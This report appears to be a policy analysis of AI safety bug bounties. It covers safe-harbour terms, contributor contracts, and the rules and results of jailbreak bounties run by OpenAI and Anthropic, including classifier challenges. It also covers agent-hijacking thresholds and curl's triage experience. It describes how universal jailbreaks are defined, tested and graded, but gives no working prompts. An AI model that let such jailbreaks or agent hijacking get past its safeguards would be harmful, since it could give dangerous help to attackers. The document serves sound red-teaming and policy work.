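OpenAI responded to an early draft of the 2024 proposal by extending its safe harbour to research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety, but Longpre and colleagues still found its scope unclear. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a February 2025 brief from Stanford's AI institute (HAI), concluded that no major foundation model developer offered comprehensive protection.

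A broader survey, *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025), examined 264 companies with substantial AI products and found that 36% had no public channel for reporting flaws. Safe-harbour clauses appeared in 67% of the reporting policies that mentioned AI and 18% of those that did not, which works out at roughly a fifth of all the companies. These clauses may also not protect red-teamers who report jailbreaks, since only three of the 11 policies that mentioned jailbreaking accepted such reports.

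HackerOne introduced standard terms for AI research on 20 January 2026. Companies that adopt them promise to refrain from legal action over good-faith research, grant limited exemptions from their terms of service, and support researchers if third parties sue them (HackerOne (2026)). The terms cover only systems the adopting company owns or controls.

HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* guidance sets three conditions for a strong promise of protection. Protection should start when the research starts, even if the researcher has not yet submitted a report or accepted any terms. The company should not decide alone whether the researcher acted in good faith, or withdraw protection afterwards because of a disagreement.

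It is harder to tell how many companies have adopted the AI terms. HackerOne's announcement named no adopters, and companies have to opt in, whereas new programmes receive the older terms for security research by default. Although the older terms date from 2022, pwnkit's *HackerOne Program Audit* (2026) found that only 171 of the 590 programmes visible to one researcher's account had them in May 2026. This count covers only one account on one platform, but it suggests that standard terms spread slowly.

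Anthropic uses its own wording on HackerOne. In the version of 7 May 2026, it promises not to sue people who make a good-faith effort to follow its policy, but it alone decides who has done so ("in our sole determination"). Longpre and colleagues criticised this kind of condition in 2024. Anthropic softens it by presuming good faith if researchers follow its guidelines. But jailbreaks are outside this bounty's scope, and Anthropic asks people to report them by email, so it is unclear how far the promise protects someone who finds one. Meta also limits protection to people who act in good faith and comply fully with its terms.

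GitHub provides a fuller model for security research. It promises not to sue or notify the police over accidental or good-faith violations and grants a limited exemption from its site rules. A tester who makes an honest mistake is safer under this wording than under a promise that requires full compliance.

### Contract terms that protect contributors

Safe harbour covers lawsuits and sometimes bans, but most disputes are more ordinary. Piao and colleagues cite earlier studies in which bounty hunters complained of slow responses, arguments over severity and too little feedback. All of these problems hurt contributors, and a buyer can address most of them in the contract.

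The most common risk to contributors is unpaid time. They may wait weeks for a decision and then earn nothing. Among policies that mention AI, 65% make some service commitment, such as a response time, compared with 31% of other policies. Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports to its public bounty within three business days, but sets no deadline for a decision. An acknowledgement takes the buyer little effort and gives the contributor no income. A better contract sets separate deadlines for the acknowledgement, the decision and the payment, for example three, 30 and 45 days after submission.

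A buyer can also save money by downgrading a serious finding or calling it a duplicate, and the contributor usually can't check. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, reported that OpenAI's safety bounty had rewarded six vulnerabilities and recently paid an average of $250, its minimum. Its writer thought robust systems were the most likely explanation, but also considered that OpenAI might be narrowing what counted to spend less. Buyers would help settle such doubts by giving written reasons based on a published severity scale and, for duplicates, the date of the earlier report. Contributors also need a way to appeal to someone who did not make the original decision.

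The rules should stay fixed once someone has sent in a report. Anthropic applies the policy in force when a researcher disclosed the vulnerability, even if it later changes the terms. This helps protect contributors from a buyer who learns of an expensive flaw and then narrows the scope.

Contributors can lose more from an account ban than the bounty is worth. Longpre and colleagues note that repeated suspensions without refunds can cost a researcher hundreds of dollars, and that bans on credit cards and email addresses make it hard to open a new account. Losing access can also end a contributor's other research. A contract can provide a separate test account and a fast appeal, and promise not to penalise personal accounts for authorised work. Anthropic already requires testers in its public bounty to use a HackerOne email address and label their requests, which makes authorised traffic easier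 to recognise.

Some of this work exposes people to violent, sexual or hateful material. Ahmad and colleagues recognise that this can cause psychological harm, and they recommend mental health support, fair pay and informed consent. Someone on a bounty who stops because the material is upsetting loses the whole reward, whereas an hourly contract can pay for breaks and let the person switch topics without losing earned income. These protections matter most for workers assigned by an outsourcing firm, because they have less freedom to refuse. Longpre and colleagues collected complaints from researchers who had chosen safety research, so those complaints are a poor guide to the pay or welfare of outsourced workers.

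Contracts should set a date after which contributors may publish their findings. Anthropic says it supports public disclosure but asks researchers to wait for its written confirmation. It sets no time limit, so a slow reply can delay publication indefinitely. A contract could allow publication after 90 days, with one extension if the buyer explains why a fix will take longer. For findings about dangerous biology, it could allow the contributor to publish a summary on that date, without the prompts or outputs. The contributor could then show an employer what the work achieved, and the public would learn that a safeguard had failed.

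### Paying people in other countries

Sanctions and visa rules can prevent skilled, honest contributors from being paid. METR warns that payment may be illegal or extremely impractical if a person's bank account is in a country under US sanctions, such as Russia, or if the person is in the United States on a visa that does not permit paid work. It reserves the right not to pay in these cases. Anthropic's public bounty excludes anyone who is on a sanctions list or lives in a country under US sanctions.

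Visa limits may affect a large group, because many bounty hunters are students and student visas often restrict paid work. A student under such a restriction may be allowed to do the same task unpaid, but a buyer who accepts this gets free labor because of the contributor's immigration status.

A US buyer normally also checks tax status before paying, by collecting a W-9 form from US taxpayers or a W-8BEN from individuals abroad. Depending on how long the work lasts and how much the buyer controls it, a contributor may count as an employee under local law, which can bring payroll taxes and employment rights. This is much more likely for someone who works fixed hours on a long retainer than for someone paid a single bounty.

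METR asks people who are unsure whether they can be paid to contact it before they start a task. A buyer can go further and ask all applicants about their country of residence, bank location, visa and tax status before admitting them. These questions take a few minutes to answer, and a contributor who learns only after submitting a task that they can't be paid may have lost weeks of work.

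## Setting the rules of a bounty for breaking safeguards

Once contributors know that a buyer can pay them, they need to know what it will pay for. A bounty needs a condition that both the buyer and the contributor can check. "Find out whether our safeguard works" is too vague, because two honest people can disagree about whether an answer counts as a failure.

### Turning an aim into a condition

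OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that got GPT-5 to answer ten questions about biological and chemical safety, starting from a clean chat and without setting off moderation. Each of these requirements prevents a different problem.

If the buyer doesn't set the same questions for everyone, contributors will choose the ones that the safeguard handles worst, or ones that sound alarming but are harmless. The buyer then has no common measure for comparing reports. Requiring more questions also makes the bounty harder to win. A method with an independent 80% chance of success on each question has an 11% chance of passing every question in a set of ten, and a 33% chance in a set of five.

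Requiring one method for all the questions helps distinguish a general weakness from a series of lucky successes. Someone who works on each question separately may eventually get ten answers, but this doesn't show that an attacker could get reliable help with a long project. The buyer should state how much a contributor may change the method between questions. OpenAI's requirement of a single prompt is easier to check than a requirement of one "method" or "strategy", but it excludes some methods that would be just as useful to an attacker.

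A clean chat has no earlier messages. If contributors could start from a long conversation, the buyer would have to rebuild it to confirm the result, and would have more trouble telling whether the model supplied the dangerous details or repeated what the contributor typed. The moderation condition rules out attacks that work but trigger an alarm. A real attacker who triggers one may lose the account before getting far. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), two months earlier, did not include this condition.

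The buyer also needs a standard for how detailed an answer must be. The buyer will pay for textbook facts if the standard is too low, and may refuse to pay for an answer that would help someone do harm if it is too high. In a public test in February 2025, Anthropic compared each answer with one from a model without safeguards and passed it if the two shared enough detail. OpenAI asks for successful answers but does not define success in its public terms, so applicants have to trust its judgement.

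A dispute in June 2026 shows why the grading standard and the model version both matter. Shortly after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots and claimed to have jailbroken it. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs did not come from Fable 5 and that the others contained only general, public information. Fable 5 sends sensitive requests to an older model, so an answer may not come from the model the tester selected. Agreed rules would have given both sides a way to settle the question, but without them Anthropic judged a claim against its own product.

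The rules may need to name the product as well as the model, because a company can put different filters on the same model in different products. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) therefore covered GPT-5.5 only in Codex Desktop, a coding application. The buyer should also keep the safeguard the same during the test. If the buyer repairs it partway through, contributors lose unfinished work and the results don't apply to any single system.

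Finally, the rules need terms for partial success. Without them, a contributor who gets nine answers out of ten earns nothing and has little reason to report the method. OpenAI's GPT-5 bounty promised $10,000 to the first team that answered all ten questions with several prompts, and allowed smaller awards at OpenAI's discretion. But contributors can't rely on a discretionary award when they decide whether to take part. A buyer could instead publish a scale, such as $2,000 for five questions, $8,000 for eight and $25,000 for all ten. This would cost more, but the buyer would learn about weaknesses that an all-or-nothing bounty leaves hidden.

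### Two tests of Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic's bounties test *classifiers*, which are separate AI systems that screen users' requests and the model's answers. Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* announced the first of these tests in August 2024, with rewards of up to $15,000 for new universal jailbreaks. The announcement also mentions an existing invitation-only bounty for safety flaws in chatbot output, although Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) reported at the time that no technology company had a formal process for paying outsiders who found such flaws.

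In one test, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours, by Anthropic's estimate, attacking a prototype safeguard for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. To succeed, a participant needed a single jailbreak that drew detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions, and nobody found one.

The prototype also refused too many harmless requests and cost a lot to run. Anthropic then built a cheaper version that increased refusals of ordinary requests by only 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in its sample. No one could break a safeguard that blocked every request, so a buyer should publish the rate of mistaken refusals next to the bounty result.

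Anthropic opened this version to the public from 3 to 10 February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. It counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. The test began without cash prizes. On 5 February, Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight questions and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

Nobody passed all eight questions during the first five days, but four individuals or teams did so in the last two. The prizes may have drawn more effort, or people may have needed several days. One team had a clear universal jailbreak. Anthropic considered another entry borderline because its method needed substantial changes for some questions and the participant had to supply parts of the last answer. The other two used several separate jailbreaks, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge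 Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*.

Anthropic paid the four $55,000 in total, $25,000 more than it had promised, because it also rewarded the two who had missed the announced prizes. But the other participants could not have known about the extra money when they decided how long to keep trying.

The $55,000 averages about $162 for each of the 339 participants, or $15 per estimated hour. Four winners received all the money, and about 99% of participants received nothing, including two who passed seven questions. The average may also be too high, because the participant total seems to leave out people who tried the first question and failed. Anthropic's chart shows 339 users passing that question, the same as its total number of participants.

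Under an all-or-nothing condition, a single grading error can also lose a contributor the whole bounty. Anthropic later found that its automated grader had refused to mark about 1% of submissions, including 10% of those for the fourth question. A rerun would have changed the outcome for 0.26% of all submissions. Most people affected had submitted again, and Anthropic regraded the attempts of the two people who had stopped at the last question.

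### What an unclaimed bounty shows

If nobody claims a bounty, the buyer knows only that no participant reported a winning method. Someone may have found one and kept it secret, or found a method that worked on nine questions out of ten, too few to win. Participants may also have missed a winning method by chance.

Suppose testers find universal jailbreaks at random, at a constant average rate. If that rate were one per 1,000 hours, 3,000 hours of testing would still find none about 5% of the time. Anthropic's first test is therefore reasonable evidence that the rate for its prototype was below one per 1,000 hours. But a determined group of five working full-time could put in 1,000 hours in five weeks. If only half of the participants' hours came from people with a realistic chance of success, the limit weakens to one per 500 skilled hours.

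The public demonstration produced one clear universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours. At that rate, a 3,000-hour test like the prototype's would produce none about 44% of the time. The prototype could therefore have gone unbroken by luck, even if it was no stronger than the later version. The tests also differed in their questions, their participants and the safeguard itself, so the results can't show which of these differences mattered.

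Anthropic says its demonstration was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned immediately whether an answer was good enough, whereas an attacker would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged, while in normal use it could repair their weaknesses and watch for users who repeatedly set them off. Real attackers also have advantages, such as having more than a week and not needing to answer all eight questions.

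A bounty may reveal little about how a model will hold up under other kinds of testing. Anthropic reported that an external bounty on Claude Fable 5, run before the model's release in June 2026, produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. By the calculation above, this result rules out only rates higher than about one universal jailbreak per 333 hours. AISI, however, made progress towards a universal jailbreak within a brief initial testing period. A small expert team may therefore provide better evidence than many bounty hours.

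Faults narrower than a universal jailbreak can also matter. Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify some software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. On 12 June, three days after the model's release, the US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone because it could not check users' nationality. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, Anthropic objected that testers had spent thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak, though it expected someone to find one eventually.

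The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the fault was minor, since several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. Even if this is right, the government could not have learned about faults of this kind from the absence of a universal jailbreak. 0DIN, a bounty programme for generative AI, counted 11 jailbreaks that already worked on Fable 5. 0DIN makes its money from such finds, but its count is compatible with Anthropic's account, because a model can have many narrow faults and no known universal jailbreak.

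A buyer can make a negative result more informative by also publishing any lesser vulnerabilities found. In tests of a later set of classifiers, Anthropic reported 1,700 hours of red-teaming, 198,000 attempts, one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. It would also help to publish how many people got past the safeguard on each question, because a safeguard that often fails on nine questions out of ten is much weaker than one that rarely fails on any.

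### Paying by severity

A bounty could grade jailbreaks by severity instead of using all-or-nothing rules. Anthropic's draft scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, published in July 2026, has five levels, from informational to critical, each meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Anthropic sets the level by adding up scores for four things: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it works on, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily an attacker could learn of it. Reviewers can then raise the level but not lower it.

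A buyer could attach a price to each level, but Anthropic designed the scale to judge danger, not the value of a report. A confidential method that took months of specialist work scores zero for ease of discovery, while a public one gets the full score. A bounty based on the total score would therefore pay less for the find that took the most skill. A buyer would do better to leave out the ease-of-discovery score when setting payments.

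The date of assessment also matters, because the scale compares a jailbreak with the tools available at the time. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that leads a model to find Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software. The jailbreak would have scored highly in December 2021, before other tools could find the flaw, but would score zero today. If a bounty used such a scale, the buyer should judge each report by the tools available on the day it arrived. Otherwise, slow triage could reduce a contributor's pay.

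Anthropic has opened a HackerOne channel for reports of cybersecurity jailbreaks in Fable 5, but has not mentioned a reward in its announcements. It has also begun to report results by severity. It found no evidence of a critical jailbreak in the later Fable 5.1, which leaves open whether there were less serious ones.

### How the terms have changed

In May 2025, Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of unreleased classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic (2025) announced that the programme that followed covered Claude Opus 4 and stayed open to applications. The maximum had risen to $35,000 by mid-2026, though this figure comes from the forum post *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, not from Anthropic's announcements.

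OpenAI kept its top biology reward at $25,000 for three rounds. According to OpenAI, it turned the bounty into a standing private programme in July 2026 and doubled the reward.

| Announced | System under attack | What a winner had to do | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Anthropic's prototype classifiers | Answer ten questions with one method | $15,000 |
| February 2025 | Anthropic's updated classifiers | Answer eight questions with one method | $20,000 |
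| May 2025 | Anthropic's unreleased classifiers | Find a method that works across many topics | $25,000 |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Answer ten questions with one prompt | $25,000 |
| September 2025 | GPT-5 | The same, without setting off moderation | $25,000 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 in Codex Desktop | Answer five questions with one prompt, without setting off moderation | $25,000 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6, and GPT-5.5 until 27 July | Defeat OpenAI's set biology challenge with a universal jailbreak | $50,000 |

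The rewards are hard to compare because the tasks also changed. OpenAI halved the number of questions in April 2026, which should make winning easier against an equally strong safeguard. But it also dropped the fixed $10,000 prize for using several prompts, so a contributor who came close was guaranteed less. The doubled reward in July prevents a drop in expected pay only if the chance of success has fallen by no more than half.

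Unlike short rounds, a standing programme also lets contributors keep working when a new model arrives, and past applicants do not have to apply again. The earlier terms limited the reward to the first winner, but the July announcement does not, so the search can continue after one find.

OpenAI's announcements do not give results for the earlier rounds, and its confidentiality terms prevent participants from publishing their own. The higher reward could mean that nobody had won, or that OpenAI had received useful reports and wanted more. Outsiders therefore cannot use these rounds as evidence that the safeguards work.

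### Public bounties that exclude jailbreaks

The private bounties cover a few dangerous subjects. OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty, which opened in March 2026, mainly covers other faults: attacks that hijack a user's AI agent, harmful actions by OpenAI's own agents, leaks of the company's proprietary information, and ways around account controls such as bans. SecurityWeek reported that the maximum reward is $7,500, for severe faults that the finder can reproduce consistently.

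Google opened a dedicated bounty for AI products in October 2025. It pays for reports of flaws that could lead to problems such as unauthorised actions by an AI system, leaks of private data or theft of a model's parameters. It pays more for a flaw in a major product such as Search than for one in NotebookLM, a research and note-taking tool. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* and Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* give different maximums, probably because the larger figure includes bonuses.

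Both companies exclude ordinary jailbreaks. Google considers a reward programme the wrong way to deal with problems in a model's content and asks people to report them through its products. OpenAI still gives much the same reason as in 2023, that such faults have no simple fix. For example, it excludes jailbreaks that make a model use rude language or repeat facts that can be found with a search engine. Google's older *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* similarly exclude harmful answers already available online.

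These exclusions also save money and triage time, since a company that paid for every harmless jailbreak would learn little.

OpenAI's argument about repair is weaker for companies that use separate classifiers, because they can make good use of a report of one dangerous jailbreak. After the Amazon report, Anthropic took less than three weeks to train a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. However, the new classifier also blocked more harmless coding requests, and it may not stop different techniques.

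The forum post accepts that some jailbreaks are trivial but argues that companies should pay for those that give dangerous information. OpenAI does this for biology, but only through its private programme. Payment for a serious chemical jailbreak is less certain. The public bounty considers other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have a clear, separate fix, which a jailbreak might not have. Extending the public bounty to serious harm in a few listed subjects would cover such jailbreaks while still excluding complaints about rude language.

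Unpaid reporting channels, such as Anthropic's email address for jailbreaks, are a poor substitute for a bounty if companies don't answer. In December, iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) reported a researcher's complaint that Anthropic had not replied to such emails and that a reported jailbreak still worked. The complaint is one person's account, but it came after Anthropic had announced in June that a team would monitor its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock.

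### How often must a fault recur?

OpenAI requires agent-hijacking attacks to succeed at least 50% of the time. The forum post calls this far too strict, because a terrorist group would need only one successful jailbreak. Even a jailbreak that works on 5% of attempts has a 64% chance of working at least once in 20 tries.

The post applies the threshold to every report, but OpenAI's announcement applies it only to hijacked agents. For other faults, the rules quoted in the post require consistent reproduction, except when a less reliable fault has a high impact and the researcher can show that it is not a fluke. The post's summary of Google's terms lists no percentage. According to Anthropic, its security bounty requires steps that its staff can reproduce but sets no percentage.

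Even for hijacked agents, a 50% threshold can exclude serious faults. If 10,000 agents read a malicious message that works 5% of the time, it hijacks about 500 of them. The best argument for the threshold is that rare faults take more attempts to check. A buyer needs about 59 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing a fault at least once if it works 5% of the time, while five attempts give a 97% chance if it works half the time. Engineers also need many more attempts to confirm that they have repaired a rare fault.

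Repeating a test takes little work when software can do it automatically, and more when each attempt needs a new account and a realistic set of files. A buyer could ask for a log of 100 attempts, including the failures, and base the payment on both the success rate and the likely harm instead of a single threshold. The buyer would then rerun a sample of the attempts. A contributor who found a rare but dangerous fault could prove it, and the buyer would not have to investigate every strange result that happened once.

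### OpenAI's payout record

Few people have earned money from OpenAI's public safety bounty. Quinn found two rewards averaging $500 a few days after the launch. By the time of the forum post, there had been six rewards, and the average for the previous three months had fallen to the $250 minimum. Every payment in those months must therefore have been $250, and the average must have excluded the two early rewards. If the other four each earned $250, OpenAI had paid about $2,000 in total. Google had paid more than $430,000 for flaws in its AI products by the time it opened its dedicated programme, though over a longer period and for a broader set of flaws.

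The sources give different start dates for OpenAI's programme. The forum post gives July 2025, but OpenAI announced the launch on 25 March 2026, and Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns* dates it to the following day. OpenAI's own date is the better one for the public programme. The July date may belong to the biology bounty for ChatGPT agent, which opened that month, or to an earlier private phase of the programme.

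Six safety bounty rewards in a year would be one every two months, but the correct date puts them in roughly the first three months, or two a month. OpenAI's older security bounty averaged about 12 a month between April 2023 and March 2026. The safety bounty is much less active on either date, but the difference is smaller with the correct one.

Knowing how many reports were submitted and why some were rejected would help to show whether the products are robust, few people are looking for faults, or OpenAI rejects valid reports. The forum post recommends publishing real examples of accepted and rejected reports, with dangerous details removed. Contributors could also use these examples to judge whether a fault is likely to qualify before they spend days documenting it.

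## Separating valid reports from worthless ones

Published examples may discourage some bad reports, but someone still has to check the reports that arrive. Software projects faced this problem at scale before AI safety programmes did. The best-documented case is curl, a data transfer tool with roughly thirty billion installations. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in *The pressure* that by May 2026 he was spending almost all his working days on reports of security flaws.

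### The steps of triage

The person doing triage first checks that a report is complete and in scope. GitHub's *Raising the bar*, from May 2026, asks for a short summary, steps to reproduce the fault with evidence, and a statement of what an attacker could achieve. This check should take minutes, but AI has made reports longer. In December 2025 curl received a 736-line report, according to Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] December 27, 2025*. Stenberg now asks reporters to write the first paragraph themselves, because people who can't explain a flaw in a few sentences don't understand it well enough (*Scrutinize our assessments* and related posts).

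The next check is for duplicates. Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux kernel development, warned that anyone who finds a bug with AI tools should expect that somebody else has found it too (Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026)). Duplicates still take time because the reader has to understand the new report well enough to recognise that the flaw has already been reported.

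Then someone tries to reproduce the fault. In December 2023 a curl user sent a well-presented report of a memory flaw, with a proposed fix. Stenberg read the code three times in 19 minutes without finding the flaw, asked the reporter to explain, and closed the report that afternoon after several confused answers. Real faults can take longer to check, and in August 2025 he spent several hours tracing one that appeared reliably only when curl ran several hundred transfers at once (Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] August 8, 2025*).

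After reproducing a fault, the buyer must still decide whether it is a security flaw and how severe it is. In 2022 a reporter showed that a malicious server could send curl into an endless loop. Stenberg classed this as an ordinary bug because it seriously affected only programs that already allowed a transfer to go on forever. The reporter disagreed. One person's judgement can also change quickly. On a Friday in April 2026, Stenberg confirmed a vulnerability and then decided that it was "just a bug" (Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 18, 2026*).

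Payment is simple if each level has a fixed price. GitHub replaced its payment ranges with single amounts in July 2026 because the ranges left researchers uncertain and made work for its staff (GitHub, *Next chapter*, 2026).

The last step is an appeal. In software, reporters can appeal to an outside body through CVE, the public catalogue of known security flaws. When curl refused to list one bug, the reporter appealed to MITRE, the organisation that settles such disputes. Stenberg reported that MITRE first contacted curl on 10 February 2026, asked for its reasons two more times, and ruled in curl's favour on 24 June. An outside judge helps answer the complaint that a buyer is deciding its own case, but a contributor waiting for payment would need a much faster ruling.

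### What it costs to find one valid report

The checking time per valid report is the average number of hours spent checking each report, divided by the validity rate (the share of reports that turn out to be real and in scope). If each report takes three hours to check, the buyer spends 60 hours per valid report when 5% are valid and 20 hours when 15% are.

Three hours of work per report is a moderate figure for curl. Its security team had seven members in July 2025, and three or four of them spent 30 minutes to three hours each on every report (Stenberg (2025), *Death by a thousand slops*). That makes 1.5 to 12 hours of work per report, or 30 to 240 hours per real flaw if 5% of reports are valid.

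For a buyer that pays its reviewers, this can cost more than the bounty. Sixty hours of review at $100 an hour costs $6,000, while curl's average reward was about $1,150.

A quick first check saves most of the review time if it catches bad reports. Suppose 100 reports arrive, five of them valid, and a six-minute check correctly rejects 80 of the others. The team spends ten hours on quick checks and 60 hours reviewing the remaining 20 reports, at three hours each. That is 14 hours per valid report, instead of 60 without the check. But the saving disappears if bad reports look valid. Stenberg wrote in January 2024 that worthless reports take longer to dismiss when they are well presented.

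### The curl bounty

curl opened its bounty on HackerOne in April 2019. The project first paid rewards from donations, and later the Internet Bug Bounty, a fund supported by software companies, paid them. Stenberg considered it a success for years. By its end it had paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities.

| Period | Reports to curl | Confirmed as vulnerabilities | Checking hours per real flaw, at three hours a report | Reward |
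|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two years to spring 2022 | 129 | 13% | 23 | Yes |
| Bounty's start to the end of 2023 | 415 | 15% | 19 | Yes |
| First half of 2025 | About two a week | About 5% | 60 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | About twice the 2025 rate | 15–16% | 19–20 | No |

The decline began slowly in late 2024 and sped up in 2025. About 20% of submissions in the first half of 2025 were obvious AI junk, but this alone can't explain a validity rate of 5%, because most of the rest were wrong too. Stenberg suspected that AI had also misled many of those reporters, who hid its role better. He also complained about people who argued at length that their finding was critical but never helped to fix anything.

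Another possible cause was that people had already found the easy flaws in the first five years, though the many real flaws found in 2026 suggest that plenty remained for anyone with good enough tools.

Stenberg thought money was a large part of the problem. But in HackerOne's figures, reports to curl rose sharply over four quarters, while reports to other open-source projects that paid bounties, such as Ruby and Rails, stayed flat or fell slightly. Money may have drawn junk to curl, but it doesn't explain why curl drew so much more than the other projects.

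The bounty officially ended on 31 January 2026, as Stenberg announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*. He also moved reporting from HackerOne to GitHub. The number of reports fell, although some AI junk reached the new inbox within two weeks (Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] February 12, 2026*). GitHub's system lacked features the team needed, such as a way to publish rejected reports and labels for counting AI junk. On 1 March curl returned to HackerOne without restoring the rewards.

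Reports then became better and more frequent. In April, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that junk was no longer a problem, that almost every report used AI, and that far more of the invalid reports now described a genuine bug of some other kind. By late May, curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate.

### What changed when the money went

When asked why quality had improved that March, Stenberg replied that curl had changed nothing and "the tooling changed". Two facts support him. In mid-December 2025, while curl was still paying rewards, AI-powered tools had already found all three real flaws then awaiting publication (Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] December 13, 2025*). In an informal poll, people from more than two dozen other projects, including the Linux kernel and Firefox, also told him they saw the same trend, and curl's decision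 about its own rewards can't explain a change in all of them.

The February drop in reports is weak evidence about the effect of payment, because curl changed its reporting platform at the same time. After the project returned to HackerOne, the number of reports rose above the old level even though curl offered no reward, so people will evidently send a popular project many reports without being paid.

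Removing the reward may still have deterred some worthless reports. GitHub and Google continued to pay, and both complained of large numbers of worthless reports well after March. People reporting to all three had access to the same tools, so better tools don't by themselves stop careless reporters. The comparison is rough, since the companies have different products and far more money to offer, but it is consistent with better tools bringing the good reports and the lack of a reward discouraging people who submitted bad ones in the hope of payment.

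It is harder to tell which reporters curl lost. By mid-March no reporter had questioned the missing reward (Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] March 13, 2026*), but people who wanted to be paid had little reason to write in. Serious finds continued, including one of the worst curl flaws in a long time, which a researcher at Anthropic found in September with the company's new scanner. Curl paid nothing for that report, but Anthropic had presumably paid for the researcher's time. A buyer can't count on free work from people without such an employer.

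### False reports and too many true ones

In spring 2026, curl received about twice as many reports as in 2025, and the share that were real was about three times as high, so the team had about six times as many flaws to fix. Checking took two thirds less effort per valid report, but the team had more work than ever because each real flaw also needs a patch, a history of which versions it affects and a public advisory.

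No filter on quality can solve this. Throughout July 2026, curl stopped accepting vulnerability reports except from customers with paid support contracts. Its maintainers returned to work they had neglected, and no emergency arose, though Stenberg could not say whether attackers had gained from the pause (*Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, 2026, and earlier posts). By October, 22 vulnerabilities were awaiting the next release. Later that month, curl began handling low- and medium-severity flaws in public so that more people could help. Stenberg accepted that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit them.

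Other programmes also cut back in 2026, for different reasons:

- The Internet Bug Bounty, which HackerOne manages, stopped accepting new submissions. HackerOne's explanation was that AI-assisted research had shifted the balance between discoveries and the capacity to fix them (Briefly's *Internet Bug Bounty program hits pause on payouts*). The fund had paid out more than $1.5 million since 2012, 80% of it for finding flaws and 20% for fixing them, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*.
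- Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript programs, then paused its own bounty. It blamed neither junk nor overload: the Internet Bug Bounty had supplied its reward money, and its volunteers had no other budget (Node.js' *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding*).
- GitHub cut the rewards in its long-running public programme in July and established a permanent private one for invited researchers. It described a growing queue, and wanted to reduce low-effort and AI-generated reports while making the work more rewarding for serious researchers.
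- Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source programme on 1 October. It cited a significant rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid" (Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). Reports about its software supply chain remain eligible, and Google promised an update in the first quarter of 2027.
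- Nextcloud, which makes file-sharing software, suspended payments because of a high number of illegitimate AI-generated reports (heise online's *Due to AI*).

HackerOne's explanation concerns true reports, while GitHub, Google and Nextcloud mainly cite false ones. An organisation can receive too many of both. GrapheneOS, which makes a security-focused version of Android, says real flaws found by AI have also overwhelmed Google (Keverenge (2026), in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*).

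Before choosing a remedy, a buyer should find out whether most of the reports it receives are true. If most are false, it needs a better filter; otherwise it needs more people to make repairs, or reports that leave less repair work. Torvalds asks people who find bugs with AI to write a patch too, and Stenberg says that even an imperfect patch reduces the load. Google has started to combine OSS-Fuzz, its automatic bug-finding service, with an AI agent that drafts the repair (Google's *From finding to fixing*). Buyers can also fund the people who fix bugs.

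### Proof, and machines to check it

The most direct way to stop false reports is to require a working demonstration, as GitHub has since May 2026. GitHub welcomes AI-assisted research but holds the human researcher responsible for checking the result before submitting it.

This requirement moves work from the buyer to the contributor, who is better placed to do it. It has also become easier to meet. Stenberg says in *ignore the slop* that producing a good demonstration used to be a difficult part of the job, but AI now often does it from "a prompt or two".

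Requiring proof saves little time if a person has to run each demonstration to discover that it fails. In March 2026 Google began demanding stronger proof for some open-source reports, such as reproduction in OSS-Fuzz (CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026)). Seven months later it suspended most of the programme anyway. The stricter rules covered only some reports, so this is not a full test of them, but they evidently did not stop the flood of reports.

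Automatic reproduction deals with this weakness, because software runs the demonstration before anyone reads the report. curl already screens proposed code changes with about 200 automatic checks, which a change must pass before anyone on the team needs to look at it. Stenberg said in January 2026 that junk in code changes had not been a problem. Google's Chrome programme now prefers short reports that contain only a demonstration and the files needed to check it (Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*).

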